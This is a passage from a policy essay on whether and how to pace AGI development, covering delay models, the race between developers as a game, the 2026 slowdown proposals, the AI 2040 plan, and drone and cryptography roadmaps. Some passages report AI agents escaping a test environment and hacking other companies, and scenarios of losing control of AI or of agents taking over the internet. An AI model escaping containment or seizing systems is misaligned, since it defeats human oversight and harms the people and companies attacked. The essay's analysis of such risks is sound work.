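This result doesn't hold if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. In that case, faster growth justifies faster adoption. Even when the damage is large, faster growth can justify more adoption in the early years. The figures of 40 and 60 years also depend on assumed values for inputs that nobody knows, such as a one-in-two chance of getting stuck.

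Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely but makes high-risk ones wait until a set date. A roadmap could include such a rule. But the model is about when to use a technology, not when to invent it, and hospitals could wait decades to use AGI without anyone delaying its invention. The model supports the ordering claim only if AGI can do irreversible damage to people who have not adopted it, as a powerful hacking model can.

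The case for waiting also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans doubts this. His model generally favours faster adoption when people learn by adopting, according to the research survey in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* concludes that societies should run more small experiments to find harms early instead of pausing AI development. That is good advice for harms that show up in small experiments, but not for economy-wide ones such as the shortage of senior lawyers.

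### What the time has to achieve

Delay has no value in any of these models unless people use it to reduce the danger or learn something. In Bostrom's timing model, if safety work makes no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately or, when launching would mean almost certain death, never. Waiting a few years and then launching is always worse.

The Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for how much one month of delay is worth:

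value of a month = mA − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of another month with existing AI. If m is zero, a month's delay only adds danger.

Gan applies the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating programming to beating top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. In the model's units, that chance is A = 1.386. A month of research removes 8.6 per cent of later danger at the margin, and w is only 0.002 at the start, so the first month of delay is worth about 0.117. A month's delay becomes harmful shortly before month 16. By then the existing AI is already dangerous, and most of the steps that research could have made safer have already been taken.

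The scenario's numbers are judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Nobody has measured this for social preparation either. But the formula is still a useful way to judge a roadmap by how much later harm each month of the proposed work would prevent.

This test can be hard to pass. In the break-even illustration, a two-year roadmap has to bring the average risk below 6.25 per cent. If the roadmap has an even chance of working and otherwise leaves the risk at 10 per cent, success has to bring the risk below 2.5 per cent. If it has less than a 37.5 per cent chance of working, the delay isn't worthwhile even if success would remove the danger completely.

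Extra time did not by itself produce American compensation laws, so anyone who argues that integration should come before rapid AGI development has to defend a particular plan. The better the plan, the stronger the case for delay. A delay might be worthwhile if it is used to train inspectors and test the most dangerous systems, but a delay of the same length probably isn't if it is used for a commission whose report nobody has to answer.

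### Could a pause backfire?

Even a well-planned pause could make things worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. For example, a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or a temporary ban could become permanent.

If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a pause on training better models, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

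Gan's model suggests that a rule could prevent the leap. If computing power quadruples in a year, as the model assumes, a company that once needed half its computing power to develop AI at full speed could follow the same path a year later with an eighth, and use much of the rest for safety research. In the scenario, a one-year pause followed by this controlled restart reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. A similar pause that starts six weeks later and lets the company return to its usual research share leaves a risk of 20 per cent.

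The build-up therefore seems to cancel only part of the benefit. But Gan assumes that each gain in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it comes, while people who worry about a leap think speed itself is dangerous. The safest response is to limit the pace of development after a pause as well as during it.

Another objection is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Suppose two years of preparation reduces the risk from 10 to 5 per cent, but a careless company that built AGI first would create a risk of 20 per cent. If the delay gives that company more than about an 8 per cent chance of being first, it is no longer worthwhile. This is a strong objection to a pause that covers only some developers. A leading company can avoid much of the problem by delaying no longer than its existing lead allows, which Bostrom considers a relatively attractive kind of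 pause. The case for a longer delay depends on whether rivals would slow down too.

Finally, a pause in developing stronger models, unlike a ban on using AI, can preserve the benefits that existing models provide. Patients could still benefit from current systems that help to find drugs. If such systems greatly reduced deaths before AGI, fewer people would die during the wait, which could justify a longer pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI is already available and carries a 50 per cent risk, bringing death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

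Delay would make customers wait longer for better models, and might leave them with less computing power if companies moved some of it to safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of AI services under the cheapest plan that keeps the monthly risk below a fixed limit, if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is much less productive, they lose 13 per cent under a stricter plan.

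Companies could also make AI safer without delaying it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a company that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research and keeps developing AI at full speed. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the risk is still more than three times as high as with the one-year pause.

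## Can AGI development be paced under competition?

Even a worthwhile delay achieves little if a rival carries on. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted slower development, while more than 1,200 industry employees warned that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Premise 4, that governments and companies can pace AI development, therefore depends on whether competitors can trust or force one another to hold back.

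### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The made-up numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both would rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the American AI companies.

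That may be too pessimistic, because a payoff of 4 for winning alone means that a developer would rather do that than slow down together. A developer who thinks an uncontrolled race could kill the winner too might value winning at only 2. Slowing down is then the best response to a rival who slows down, which makes this an assurance game. If q is the chance that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 3q from slowing down and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so A should slow down whenever q is above one half.

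Developers in an assurance game mainly need reliable information about one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty for racing. In the table, racing is worth 1 more than slowing down, whatever the rival does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 1. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of 1.2 is enough, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10.

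It is hard to tell whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 statement about AI that improves itself, has signs of both. Anthropic expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits an assurance game. But it also calls the incentive to cheat quietly "enormous", because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead, which fits a prisoner's dilemma.

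Trust gets harder as the number of developers grows. If there are six, and one developer racing ahead is enough to spoil the slowdown, each has to believe that all five others will probably hold back. Even in an assurance game with the values above, a developer that treated its rivals' choices as independent would have to be about 87 per cent sure that each one would hold back.

### The case for racing and a reply

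The United States government sees China as its main rival. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces, the White House seeks "global AI dominance" and calls the plan a "roadmap to victory". In May 2026 President Trump cancelled a signing event for an order on government review of new frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). He later signed a version that relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

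The military argument for racing is that the first country with AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. If that country is an autocracy, people elsewhere could lose their freedom permanently, so slowing down while others race looks like the worst outcome in the table. A lot of money is also at stake, as Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei himself thought in January 2026 that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would continue regardless.

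In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and his co-author reply that supporters of racing greatly underestimate its dangers. They think a race could destabilise the balance between nuclear powers and would make technical safety research less likely to work. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the main reason to race is to stop an adversary from dominating, they argue, that is an equally good reason to seek an agreement that stops anyone from dominating. They think such cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a viable alternative with a much lower risk of catastrophe.

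The first two arguments in effect lower the value of racing in the table. If winning is worth 2 instead of 4, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If a race between the two has negative value for both, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival who races. Dung and his co-author conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, but that is true only if the race is that bad or a deal is available. Their argument is a strong reason for a government to try negotiating before it races, but weaker advice if its rival has already refused.

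It also applies better to countries than to companies. A country that starts a catastrophic race loses its own citizens, while a company's shareholders receive much of the profit and bear only a small part of the damage. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors about "existential risks to humanity".

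China's side of the race is less clear. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind, but says that one country cannot manage some of the most serious risks alone and that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks with the United States. This makes it harder to argue that talks would be pointless, though it is not an offer from the Chinese government to limit anything.

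### The calls to slow down

Anthropic came first, saying on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Of the year's proposals, this is the closest to the ordering claim, because the added time is meant for society to adapt as well as for alignment research.

Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would have to define what starts and ends the pause, and name a judge for disputes. Anthropic admitted that checking a pause is harder than checking nuclear weapons, because a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately,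 but thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

Anthropic asked for the means to slow or pause frontier model development, and promised to do so only if its competitors did too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) overstates this request when it says that Anthropic called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause. It also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before the request, which is a fair reason for suspicion.

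#### The July letter

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers wrote that industry, government and society might need to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". These reasons mostly concern safety and control, though oversight includes the work of public institutions.

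*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists 1,224 signers, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior people at Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was notably absent. By one count, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than employees overall.

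The two companies that endorsed the letter did so in different terms. Anthropic wanted the tools "so society can prepare". OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its head, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". OpenAI had made a similar case for resilience in 2023.

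The signers disagree about what they want, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One OpenAI employee who signed thinks the world may urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another promised to fight any permanent pause. Leaving room for both views helped to attract signatures, but it leaves open the main question of when to use the tools if they are built, and the signers might not agree on the answer.

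Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. He doubts that human security measures would work once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks stronger wording would have lost too many signatures. Soares has a point about how the letter describes the risk, but its request for tools can be useful to people who disagree with him about how large the risk is.

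#### Amodei's three steps

On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing is likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by building highly capable AI before solving alignment. They wanted the extra time for technical safety work. They described their laws as the strongest of their kind passed by any state, but their appeal for voluntary action suggests they did not think those laws would be enough.

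Eight days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, changed his position. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that escaped in July could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
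2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The step makes a later promise to slow down easier to check, which players in an assurance game need, but it does not itself slow development.

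Amodei wants the extra time mainly for alignment work. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough to teach researchers a lot. He adds that more time for public deliberation would be "surely a good thing".

This affects when he thinks a pause makes sense. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's weak models to understand the alignment of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be right for alignment research, but the argument applies much less to social preparation, as with Bostrom's case for a late pause. Someone who wants time for integration should want it earlier than Amodei does, and probably more of it.

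#### Who agreed

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the call was gaining traction among the leaders of the largest companies. Google DeepMind's leadership was also sympathetic, but the heads of Meta and Nvidia did not join. Nvidia has a commercial reason to prefer a fast pace because it sells the chips that developers race to buy. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, which shows that a company and its senior researchers can disagree.

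Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader, whatever its motives. Karpf's objection is about who should be in charge, so it doesn't weaken the case for slowing down. It is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for independent people to check compliance.

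### Agreements and legal obstacles

Companies that try to resolve the dilemma by talking to one another may break competition law. That law is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less, and a pact to release better models more slowly could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

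The suit has produced no ruling on whether public statements like these break the law, but it could make companies' lawyers more cautious, and each company would then know less about the others' plans. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research. An agreement to limit how fast models improve probably needs a law, and Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination require government support.

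On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord covers technical safety and internal control, but it provides no extra time to work on alignment or for society to adapt. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

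Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Both readings fit the text because it mentions possible future laws. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "trust and innovation are not in conflict", roughly the opposite of the view that safety requires slower innovation.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and accept on-site evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. The law would mostly allow more time for safety work. Its speed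 limits would be the first binding control on the pace of AI development in the United States.

Two international efforts followed in the same month. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Like the accord, the Paris Call focuses on technical safety and security and does not ask for extra time.

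On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is mainly about public institutions, so it is closer to societal adaptation than the Paris Call is. But it sets a deadline only for governments, not for developers. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the framework could arrive after the change it is meant to prepare for.

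### A plan to wait until 2040

The most detailed pacing scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a plan centered on an arms control deal. Two countries would regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each could take the time to become confident in its systems without fearing that the other would cut corners. They would ban rapid bursts of progress driven by automated AI research. They would also make developers publish their research, so that outsiders could learn how the models work and spot dangerous methods.

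*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises the timetable, in which the two governments first need one to two years to develop ways to check on each other without relying on trust. They track 98.5 per cent of AI chips and keep them at audited sites. AI still advances quickly in the early 2030s, but mid-decade the countries pause at models as capable as human geniuses and concentrate on alignment. They then deploy millions of these systems before anyone builds superintelligence.

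The pause in the 2030s is for technical safety, but the plan would also help society far more than Amodei's extra year or two. Ten years is long enough to train a generation of professionals and for legislatures to correct their first attempts at new laws. People could also get used to very capable AI before superintelligence arrives.

The break-even calculation in the previous section implies that a ten-year delay can be worthwhile only if the present risk of catastrophe is above 20 per cent, assuming people care about 50 years of benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the risk is 50 per cent, the plan has to bring it below 37.5 per cent, which seems a modest demand. The calculation also slightly understates the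 plan's value, because people would have the benefits of genius-level AI for part of the wait. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and counts only those 50 years should reject the plan.

#### The assumptions that carry the plan

The plan needs inspectors to find almost all of the world's AI chips, and missing even 1.5 per cent could be a problem. Suppose the largest legal project uses 20 per cent of the chips and a secret project has all of the missing 1.5 per cent, about a thirteenth as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently tripled what a project can do with the same chips each year. At that rate, the secret project would match the legal project's starting power in about two years and four months. With so few chips for experiments, it would probably improve more slowly on its own. But the plan makes legal developers publish their algorithms,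 which makes danger easier to see and also lets the secret project copy them.

Inspectors might still catch it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, and finds that research and policy changes now could make later agreements cheaper and raise fewer security concerns. Plan A also assumes that people won't be able to build untrackable computing power for about ten years. If they can do so sooner, the deal may collapse, leaving a large stock of published research available to anyone who wants to race.

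If the two governments started work on verification today, they would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. By then, according to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI will probably be doing most AI research. Until the inspectors were ready, the governments would probably have to rely on a simpler limit, such as Amodei's proposed speed limits, and each would have to accept it with much weaker evidence about the other.

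The political assumption is even harder to defend. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger does not settle who should keep the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Amodei's proposals come close to such a deal. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on chips, and he presents pacing as compatible with America's lead.

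Friedman's objection is probably the most serious. In the game above, both players get 3 if they slow down, so they have nothing to bargain over. Real governments would have to choose among many possible slowdowns that favour one side or the other, and they could fail to agree even if both preferred every one of these slowdowns to a race. Verification would not help them agree on terms, because it can only prove that a country has kept a promise it already made.

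Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's openness but says it has "no actual decision procedures". The plan describes in detail how governments would monitor and control the use of computing power, but not how they would decide together what to do with that control. During the pause of the 2030s, one government might think its models were safe enough while the other wanted two more years. Without a rule for settling this disagreement, the pause could end when the more impatient government withdrew.

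Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a stricter agreement that avoids some of these decisions. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe applications available. A halt is easier to define than ten years of controlled progress, because inspectors do not have to judge how much improvement is acceptable each year. But countries would have to give up more, and somebody would still have to decide when to lift the halt.

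### How much has slowed

Anthropic has promised to slow down if its rivals verifiably do, and has begun working with independent evaluators. The accord's six signers have promised audits and oversight. None of these promises limits the speed of development, and nobody can fine a company for breaking them. The proposals that would limit it, Amodei's law and Plan A, are not yet binding.

The clearest case of a slowdown came from a single company. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause training, but the pause was a response to an accident rather than the result of an agreement. OpenAI presented a broad range of more autonomous products on the day it and its competitors signed the accord. The largest investors in AI infrastructure kept spending heavily while calls for pacing were at their height. Amodei wrote in November that "everything is happening faster".

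Pacing may still be possible. Amodei changed his mind within eight months, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far short of a treaty, but it would give the two governments some practice in sharing uncomfortable information. Premise 4 is better described as unmet than as false, and a roadmap that depends on a long delay would be unwise at present.

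The tools for pacing also take time to build, and a country can fund that work before deciding to slow down. While AI development continues at full speed, governments could fund research on how to track chips, train inspectors and draft rules for ending a pause. This work therefore belongs to the funding claim. If governments wait to start it until everyone agrees that a slowdown is necessary, the agreement may come a year or two before anyone can check that the others are keeping to it.

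## What makes a plan a roadmap, and which existing plans qualify

A roadmap is a plan that specifies which work comes first, who does it and who pays. Governments can start training inspectors and drafting laws before anyone agrees to slow AI down, but someone still has to make those decisions. Many people use the word more loosely. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan a roadmap, and an American advocacy group used the word for a list of seven principles for AI, but neither document specifies what a body such as a health ministry should do by a given date.

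### Seven elements

A full roadmap has seven elements. The example below is an invented plan for hospitals that let AI read scans.

1. An outcome that people can check. By the end of 2029, every hospital that lets AI read scans without a doctor has insurance that covers missed tumours.
2. A starting point. The health ministry counts how many hospitals use AI this way now, and how many of them have insurance.
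3. Dated steps. A trial in 20 hospitals starts in March 2027, and a draft liability rule follows by September 2028.
4. Dependencies, meaning which steps have to wait for others. Nobody can sensibly draft the rule until the trial has shown how often the AI misses tumours that doctors find.
5. Responsible bodies. The ministry runs the trial, a named office drafts the rule, and parliament votes on it.
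6. A budget. The trial costs €30 million, and the ministry has the money.
7. Rules for revision. The ministry reviews the plan every January, and whenever hospitals start using a new type of system.

Dependencies are easy to leave out of a plan, but they determine how long it takes. If the trial takes 12 months, drafting six, parliament 12 and the insurers three, the total is 33 months, so a ministry that starts in March 2027 finishes in December 2029. That is too late if AGI arrives in 2028. Hiring more people to draft the rule would save a few months at most. Parliament could save more by debating the main choices during the trial. The ministry can see this only because it has written down which steps depend on which.

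The dates apply to the ministry's own work, not to progress in AI. The ministry can set a fixed deadline for preparing a paralegal retraining scheme, even if the scheme opens only when AI can do most paralegal work.

### Principles, strategies and scenarios

A list of principles describes what people want to protect. The principle that a person should always be responsible for a diagnosis would help the ministry judge a draft liability rule, but not decide when to write one, so an official could sincerely support it for ten years without doing anything.

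A strategy sets a goal and a general way of reaching it, such as making a country a leader in medical AI by giving developers access to hospital records. This is more useful to officials choosing between projects, but they still need to work out the order of the steps, the cost and who is in charge.

A scenario is not a roadmap if nobody has agreed to carry out its tasks, even if it contains many dates. No government has adopted *AI 2040*, for instance.

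Planners need all of these, so it is a mistake to publish one and treat the planning as finished. They can use principles to help choose an outcome, and a scenario to find which steps would fail if AI improved faster than expected.

### Drones: permission in stages

The United States has a real roadmap for one new technology, drones, and its record is long enough to judge. In 2012 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until September 2015 to bring drones safely into the airspace that other aircraft use. The agency published its first roadmap, *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System*, in 2013.

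The FAA described three stages for regulating drones. During "accommodation", it approves operators case by case and restricts what they can do. During "integration", drones that meet new standards fly routinely. During "evolution", the agency keeps updating its rules as the technology changes.

Progress from one stage to the next depends on research. Pilots have to see and avoid other aircraft, but a drone has nobody on board to do this, so it needs equipment that detects and avoids them. The FAA expected an industry committee to produce preliminary standards for this equipment by the third quarter of 2015 and final ones a year later, after tests. The FAA would then issue its own technical standard in early 2017.

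Two features of this timetable would suit a roadmap for AI. First, the FAA gave less precise dates for steps further away. It set a target quarter for steps due before October 2015, a year or range of years for later ones, and no date for anything more than five years off. Second, it dated some steps relative to others. For example, air traffic controllers were to be trained within six months of a new rule on small drones, so when the rule was late, the training date moved back too.

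The rule and almost everything else were very late. Hampton, the government auditor responsible for aviation, gave Congress most of the dates below in *FAA’s Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014).

| Step | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Choose six test sites | August 2012 | December 2013 |
| Write a comprehensive plan | November 2012 | September 2013 |
| Publish the roadmap | February 2013 | November 2013 |
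| Start a project at a test site | February 2013 | April 2014 |
| Issue a final rule on small drones | August 2014 | 2016 |
| Integrate drones safely | September 2015 | Still under way |
| Issue a final rule on flights beyond the operator's sight | December 2026 | Still under review |

The last row comes from *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), which reports that the rule was still with federal reviewers five months after its submission. The FAA's 2013 roadmap defined the "long term" as 2022 to 2026, so routine flights of this kind still lack a rule at the end of that period.

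Hampton attributed the delays partly to technology. Nobody had a mature system for avoiding collisions or a reliable way to keep a drone in contact with its operator. Other causes were organisational. An advisory committee had worked with the FAA for more than nine years without agreeing on minimum performance standards. Regional safety inspectors got their drone assignments from one office but reported to managers in another, who had different priorities.

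The roadmap also lacked some of the seven elements. The FAA called its target dates "not commitments" unless the law required them. It also had no single budget for the work, and Hampton recommended that it draw one up. He added that it was still unclear what "full integration" would involve, so nobody could have checked whether the agency had achieved it. The FAA had promised to update the roadmap every year, but the third edition came out in 2020, seven years after the first.

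These delays were less dangerous than they look, because a company generally needed the FAA's permission to fly drones commercially. When a rule was late, the company had to wait or ask for an exemption. Nextgov/FCW's *FAA looks to 2016 for drone rules* (2015) reports that the FAA had granted only seven of 159 exemption requests by early December 2014, but more than 1,700 exemptions by the following September. Under this staged permission, missed dates mainly hurt drone companies and the people they could have served. Some danger remained, since the FAA was receiving about 25 reports a month of drones or model aircraft flying near other aircraft.

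Missing a date in an AI roadmap would usually have the opposite effect. Developers can release most models without anyone's permission, so people would have the AI before the rule was in place. For a government copying the FAA's approach, the power to refuse permission is more important than the timetable.

The FAA in effect applied the ordering claim to one technology, since research and standards had to come before routine flights. The wait has been far longer than Congress intended. It has also delayed benefits. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to transform emergency response, logistics and infrastructure inspection. Studying the problem did not always reduce the work remaining, either. An earlier round of trials identified more challenges, and *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a new round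 that follows it, at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. Anyone who proposes to hold back AGI until a study is complete should expect the same.

### Cryptography: a plan that was ready early

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers exchange secrets without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians have long known that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the most common kinds. So before anyone had built such a computer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics.

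The US government also set deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant encryption. Federal agencies originally had until 2035 to finish, but an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems have to use quantum-resistant algorithms. Google set itself a deadline of 2029.

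On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster. Eight large technology companies supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and did not publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

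The planners had prepared for quantum computers, but the new danger came from AI. Their plan still worked because the replacement does not share the weaknesses that the AI companies found. Anthropic and OpenAI could respond by moving their deadlines forward. They now intend to finish switching in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to switch their most critical systems sooner. Without the standards, engineers would have had to start designing and testing a replacement after the weaknesses were found.

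This is good evidence for the funding claim. The early work proved useful even though the people who commissioned it expected the wrong threat. That was partly luck, since the weaknesses could have been in the new mathematics instead of the old. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards. It found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto linked this research to the NSA's warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to the warning.

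Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility": building systems so that their owners can replace the cryptography again without disrupting everything else. This builds the ability to revise the plan into the systems themselves. An organisation that installed the new algorithms with no easy way to replace them would have carried out the plan, but would still be badly placed if those algorithms failed.

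The preparation had gaps too. The NSA's advice in December 2026 included making an inventory of the public-key algorithms in use, so some organisations evidently did not know which ones they were using. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells security products, warned that operators of critical infrastructure might lack the money and staff to move quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but setting a deadline does not fund new equipment. The delay already matters. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA believes adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, which they can store and read once they find a way to break the encryption. Some equipment on sale today may also be impossible to secure later.

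### Why AGI is harder to plan for

Both groups of planners had a fairly clear idea of success. The FAA could compare drones with ordinary aircraft, and a bank can check whether it has replaced an algorithm. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a society has adapted to AGI, and no substitute exists that everyone could switch to if AGI turned out to be unsafe.

Incentives were also better than they are in AI. A bank that improves its cryptography protects its own customers even if other banks do nothing, whereas a frontier developer that slows down to let society prepare may lose its lead. The FAA also faced a competitive industry, but it could forbid every American company to fly until the rules were ready.

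Preparing for AGI would also be harder to coordinate. The FAA had trouble coordinating offices within a single agency, while AGI would affect many more institutions at once, and their preparations would depend on one another. For example, a school cannot sensibly redesign a course for future lawyers until the profession has decided what junior lawyers will do, and that depends on what courts will accept from AI.

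Even these easier problems have taken longer than the two or three years governments have left if Hassabis is right about AGI. Drone integration has been going on for more than 14 years, and the original deadline for federal cryptography was still nine years away when AI exposed the weaknesses.

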